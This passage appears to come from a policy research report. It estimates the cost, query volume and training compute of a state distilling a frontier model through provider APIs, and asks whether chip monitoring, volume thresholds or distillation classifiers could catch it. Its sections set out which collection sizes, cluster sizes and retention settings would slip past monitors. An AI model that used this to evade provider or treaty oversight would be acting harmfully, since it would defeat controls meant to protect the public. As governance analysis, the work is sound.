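Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If the provider bills hidden reasoning as written text, as is usual, the narrow and broad goals cost about $40 per million tokens in the last column above, ignoring the prompts, which are short.

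Agent work needs a longer calculation, because the teacher keeps rereading the same history. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has already stored. Storing new text costs a quarter more than the normal reading price on a September rate card from Anthropic, which would make it $10 per million here. One attempt of 40 exchanges, on the same assumptions as the earlier invented task, then costs:

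- 49,000 new tokens at $10 per million, or $0.49
- 1.13 million repeated tokens at $0.20 per million, or $0.23
- 20,000 written tokens at $40 per million, or $0.80

The total is about $1.52. Without the discount for stored text it would be $10.24.

We express these volumes as shares of OpenAI's API traffic, which was 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day (OpenAI, 2025). That total presumably includes tokens read, so the agent rows below include them too. Traffic has grown since then, so the shares in the table are too high for a large provider today. The last two columns compare the number of queries with the smallest and largest campaigns that providers have disclosed, which used 16,000 and 151 million queries.

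| Goal | Case | Cost | Share of one day's traffic | Multiple of smallest campaign | Share of largest campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | $220 | 0.00006% | 0.07 | 0.0007% |
| Narrow | Middle | $3,200 | 0.0009% | 0.6 | 0.007% |
| Narrow | High | $29,000 | 0.008% | 4 | 0.04% |
| Broad | Low | $510,000 | 0.15% | 100 | 1% |
| Broad | Middle | $960,000 | 0.3% | 190 | 2% |
| Broad | High | $1.5 million | 0.4% | 300 | 3% |
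| Agent | Low | $55,000 | 0.4% | 90 | 1% |
| Agent | Middle | $300,000 | 3% | 500 | 5% |
| Agent | High | $5.5 million | 74% | 8,400 | 89% |

These are shares of a single day's traffic, although any real collection would take longer. The entire middle broad case equals about four minutes of OpenAI's API traffic.

Anthropic doesn't publish its traffic, but its revenue gives a rough idea of the volume. According to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, the company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 million a day. The middle broad case would be about half a percent of one day's revenue, and the high agent case would be 3%.

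The smallest campaign is hard to compare with the narrow cases because it consisted of attempts to extract hidden reasoning, whereas 16,000 ordinary maths questions might well go unnoticed. The next smallest, Google's, involved over 100,000 prompts, more than any of the narrow cases.

A state could afford any of the nine cases. The choice of teacher would change the bill by a factor of about five. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million written tokens, which would put the middle broad case at $1.2 million. The same case would cost $240,000 with GPT-6 Sol, at $10 per million. Anthropic's rate card also lists a 50% discount for work submitted in batches. These price differences don't change the number of requests a monitor would see.

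### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for each goal and varies one input at a time.

| Goal (queries in middle case) | Input | Range | Resulting queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (10,000) | Examples kept | 1,000 to 7,500 | 2,000 to 15,000 |
| Narrow | Queries per example | 1.1 to 8 | 5,500 to 40,000 |
| Broad (3 million) | Examples kept | 0.8 to 1.2 million | 2.4 to 3.6 million |
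| Broad | Queries per example | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 million |
| Agent (8 million) | Trajectories kept | 25,000 to 500,000 | 2 to 40 million |
| Agent | Attempts per trajectory | 2 to 3.6 | 8 to 14 million |
| Agent | Exchanges per attempt | 29 to 75 | 5.8 to 15 million |

For agent work, the number of trajectories matters far more than any other input, and it also has the weakest evidence. The broad estimate copies the size of existing datasets, which makes it look more precise than it is. A student trained on a 100,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3 did nearly as well on GPQA Diamond as one trained on the whole set. A state that accepted that level of performance would need about 300,000 queries instead of 3 million.

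The choice of goal matters more than any other single input. Moving from the middle case for a narrow goal to the middle case for a broad goal multiplies the number of queries by 300.

Hiding the teacher's reasoning could matter nearly as much. Most of the example counts for the narrow and broad goals come from teachers that showed their reasoning. By the earlier, very rough calculation, a student that can't see the reasoning might need at least 30 times as many short answers. At 30 times, the middle narrow case would rise from 10,000 queries to 300,000 and cost about $96,000, and the middle broad case would rise to 90 million queries. That narrow collection would be larger than Google's campaign and DeepSeek's first one. The factor should be much smaller for agent work and for tasks like summarising legal opinions, where the reasoning trace matters less.

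An inspector therefore can't infer much from a query count without knowing what the state's student model can already do and how much of its reasoning the teacher model outputs.

### Would chip monitoring catch the training?

The student trains only on the examples the state kept, so one pass in the middle broad case covers 8 billion tokens, a third of what the teacher wrote. One and a half passes come to 12 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, at the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is

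$$6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (12\times10^{9}) \approx 2.3\times10^{21}\ \text{operations.}$$

MIRI's draft treaty counts this kind of training as post-training, a category that covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The treaty would ban post-training above $10^{23}$ operations and other training above $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because developers have already released many strong models. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but inspectors might be able to prevent large modifications to them.

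Other rules start much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Outside the MIRI draft, the lowest is $10^{25}$ operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the thresholds in law: the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$, as did a US executive order in force until January 2025.

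| Rule | Threshold in operations | Fine-tuning runs of this size needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, report and approval | $10^{22}$ | 4 |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training | $10^{23}$ | 43 |
| MIRI draft, ban on other training | $10^{24}$ | 430 |
| Lowest in the other proposals | $10^{25}$ | 4,300 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | 4,300 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 43,000 |

So the run would fall below every threshold, though it would be within a factor of about four of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ operations. Seven passes over the same data would exceed that threshold, as would one and a half passes with a student five times the size. The narrow goal, with sixteen passes over 5,000 examples, would take about $1.2\times10^{20}$ operations, which is far below it.

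Chip inspectors would probably not see the run either. The MIRI draft would allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform $10^{22}$ operations in 7.3 days. At that rate, the broad fine-tuning run would take less than two days and the narrow one about two hours. They estimate that such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025, roughly half the cost of the teacher's answers in the middle broad case.

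Scher and colleagues settled on 16 chips partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. The cooling for a site with 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They add that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a 16-chip cluster is more than 600 times smaller than that.

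Later RL would add to the total, in some cases by a lot. The earlier example of 30 million attempts came to about $8\times10^{22}$ operations, which under the MIRI draft would need advance approval from inspectors at the site. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 16 H100s would take 58 days to do this, and longer in practice because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training on it. A longer run leaves more time in which an informant or an on-site inspection could reveal it. The smaller RL run of 300,000 attempts in one field would add less than a day at the same rate.

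### Counting the teacher's compute

An agreement could instead count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's, as the rules in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) do. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations. Under such a rule, a student of R1 would count as a run of at least that size, about 1,700 times the compute used for its own fine-tuning, and would exceed the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans new training.

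This rule closes the loophole in principle, but someone would still have to discover that the distillation had happened and identify the teacher. The rule also ignores volume, so a student trained on 1,000 answers would inherit as much compute as one trained on a million. Many recent open models have been trained on other models' text, so an agreement would need to specify which of them count as distilled.

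*A Narrow Path*, another proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no compute threshold. This rule suits distillation better, since a small dataset can produce a large gain. But an inspector could apply it only to a model that the state had declared or someone had found.

### What a volume threshold could catch

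Suppose an agreement required providers to report every organisation that sent more than a set number of requests in three months, and that each collection fell within one such period. The table shows which of the nine cases would reach each of several thresholds, and how much ordinary use would also reach them. It reuses the earlier invented agent tasks of 40 exchanges and the fraudulent dating service that Anthropic banned, which sent 169,000 requests a day.

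| Threshold | Cases that reach it | Ordinary use that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all nine | a small software team's agents in a day |
| 10,000 | all but the low narrow case | one busy developer's agents in a month |
| 100,000 | broad and agent | a larger company's agents in eleven days |
| 1 million | broad and agent | an app like the dating service in six days |
| 10 million | high agent case only | the same app in two months |

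A threshold of a million requests would catch every case of the two larger goals. Lowering it to 100,000 would flag many more companies without catching any more of the nine cases. The lower threshold could still be worthwhile if hidden reasoning pushes narrow collections up to 300,000 queries. It would also catch a state that specialised its student in one software project, which took an estimated 230,000 to 460,000 exchanges.

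But a reporting threshold low enough to include the narrow goal would also include ordinary developers. OpenAI said in 2025 that 4 million developers had built with its models. If 1% of them sent 10,000 requests in three months, OpenAI would have to report 40,000 developers under such a threshold.

Spending data gives another estimate of the false alarms. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) counted more than 1,000 Anthropic customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year in June. That is about the cost of the middle broad case, so a threshold at that level would flag roughly 1,000 customers of one provider. Anthropic doesn't say how many smaller customers it has. As a rough guide, assume that each tenfold cut in the threshold brings in ten times as many:

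| Annual spending threshold | Goal it corresponds to | Customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $960,000 | Broad, middle case | about 1,000 |
| $300,000 | Agent, middle case | about 3,300 |
| $29,000 | Narrow, high case | about 35,000 |
| $3,200 | Narrow, middle case | about 310,000 |

At an hour per customer, one analyst could check the first group in about six months. The last group would take the same analyst more than 150 years, and almost every customer in it would be innocent. The real numbers are probably higher by now, because Anthropic's revenue has grown considerably since June.

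A very high threshold doesn't isolate collectors either, because some legitimate customers use far more than any of these goals requires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone elsewhere uses even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At that rate, one user would take ten weeks to process as many tokens as the middle agent case. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant says a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If the story is accurate, that mistake cost as much as 500 broad collections.

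A volume report is therefore best used to decide whom to examine more closely. Doing this for a thousand large customers is practical, since most are established companies that can explain what they do with the output. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes some of the methods this would need. The company tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a specific organisation before acting, and it can require users to verify their identity. An agreement would need such attribution anyway, because a count per account means little when the known campaigns used hundreds or thousands of accounts.

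Even so, the threshold works best against broad distillation of reasoning and coding, which a state has the least reason to attempt because open models can already teach those skills. It is most likely to miss a narrow collection of outputs aimed at a skill that open models lack.

### What is left for narrow collections

To find a narrow collection, a monitor would have to look at what the requests ask for. Anthropic has classifiers for adversarial extraction and blocks requests when it is confident they belong to a distillation campaign. These classifiers are suited to catching attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, but a few thousand physics problems with ordinary requests for solutions are much harder to distinguish from a university department's work.

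This kind of check also depends on records that may not last. The volume of a customer's use should remain visible in billing data for years, but prompts and answers can be deleted much sooner. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable models by default, but for now it lets some eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no retention. An inspector who became suspicious of a state six months after it collected 10,000 answers might see the number of requests but not their contents. An agreement that relied on provider logs would have to set its own retention period, which would mean storing a great deal of innocent customers' confidential work.

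Providers can also restrict particular subjects, which works even when a customer sends few requests. Fable 5.2 automatically passes many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, so someone collecting answers on those subjects would often get them from a weaker teacher. But such safeguards cover only a few fields, and Anthropic found that gains from unrestricted subjects can carry over to restricted ones.
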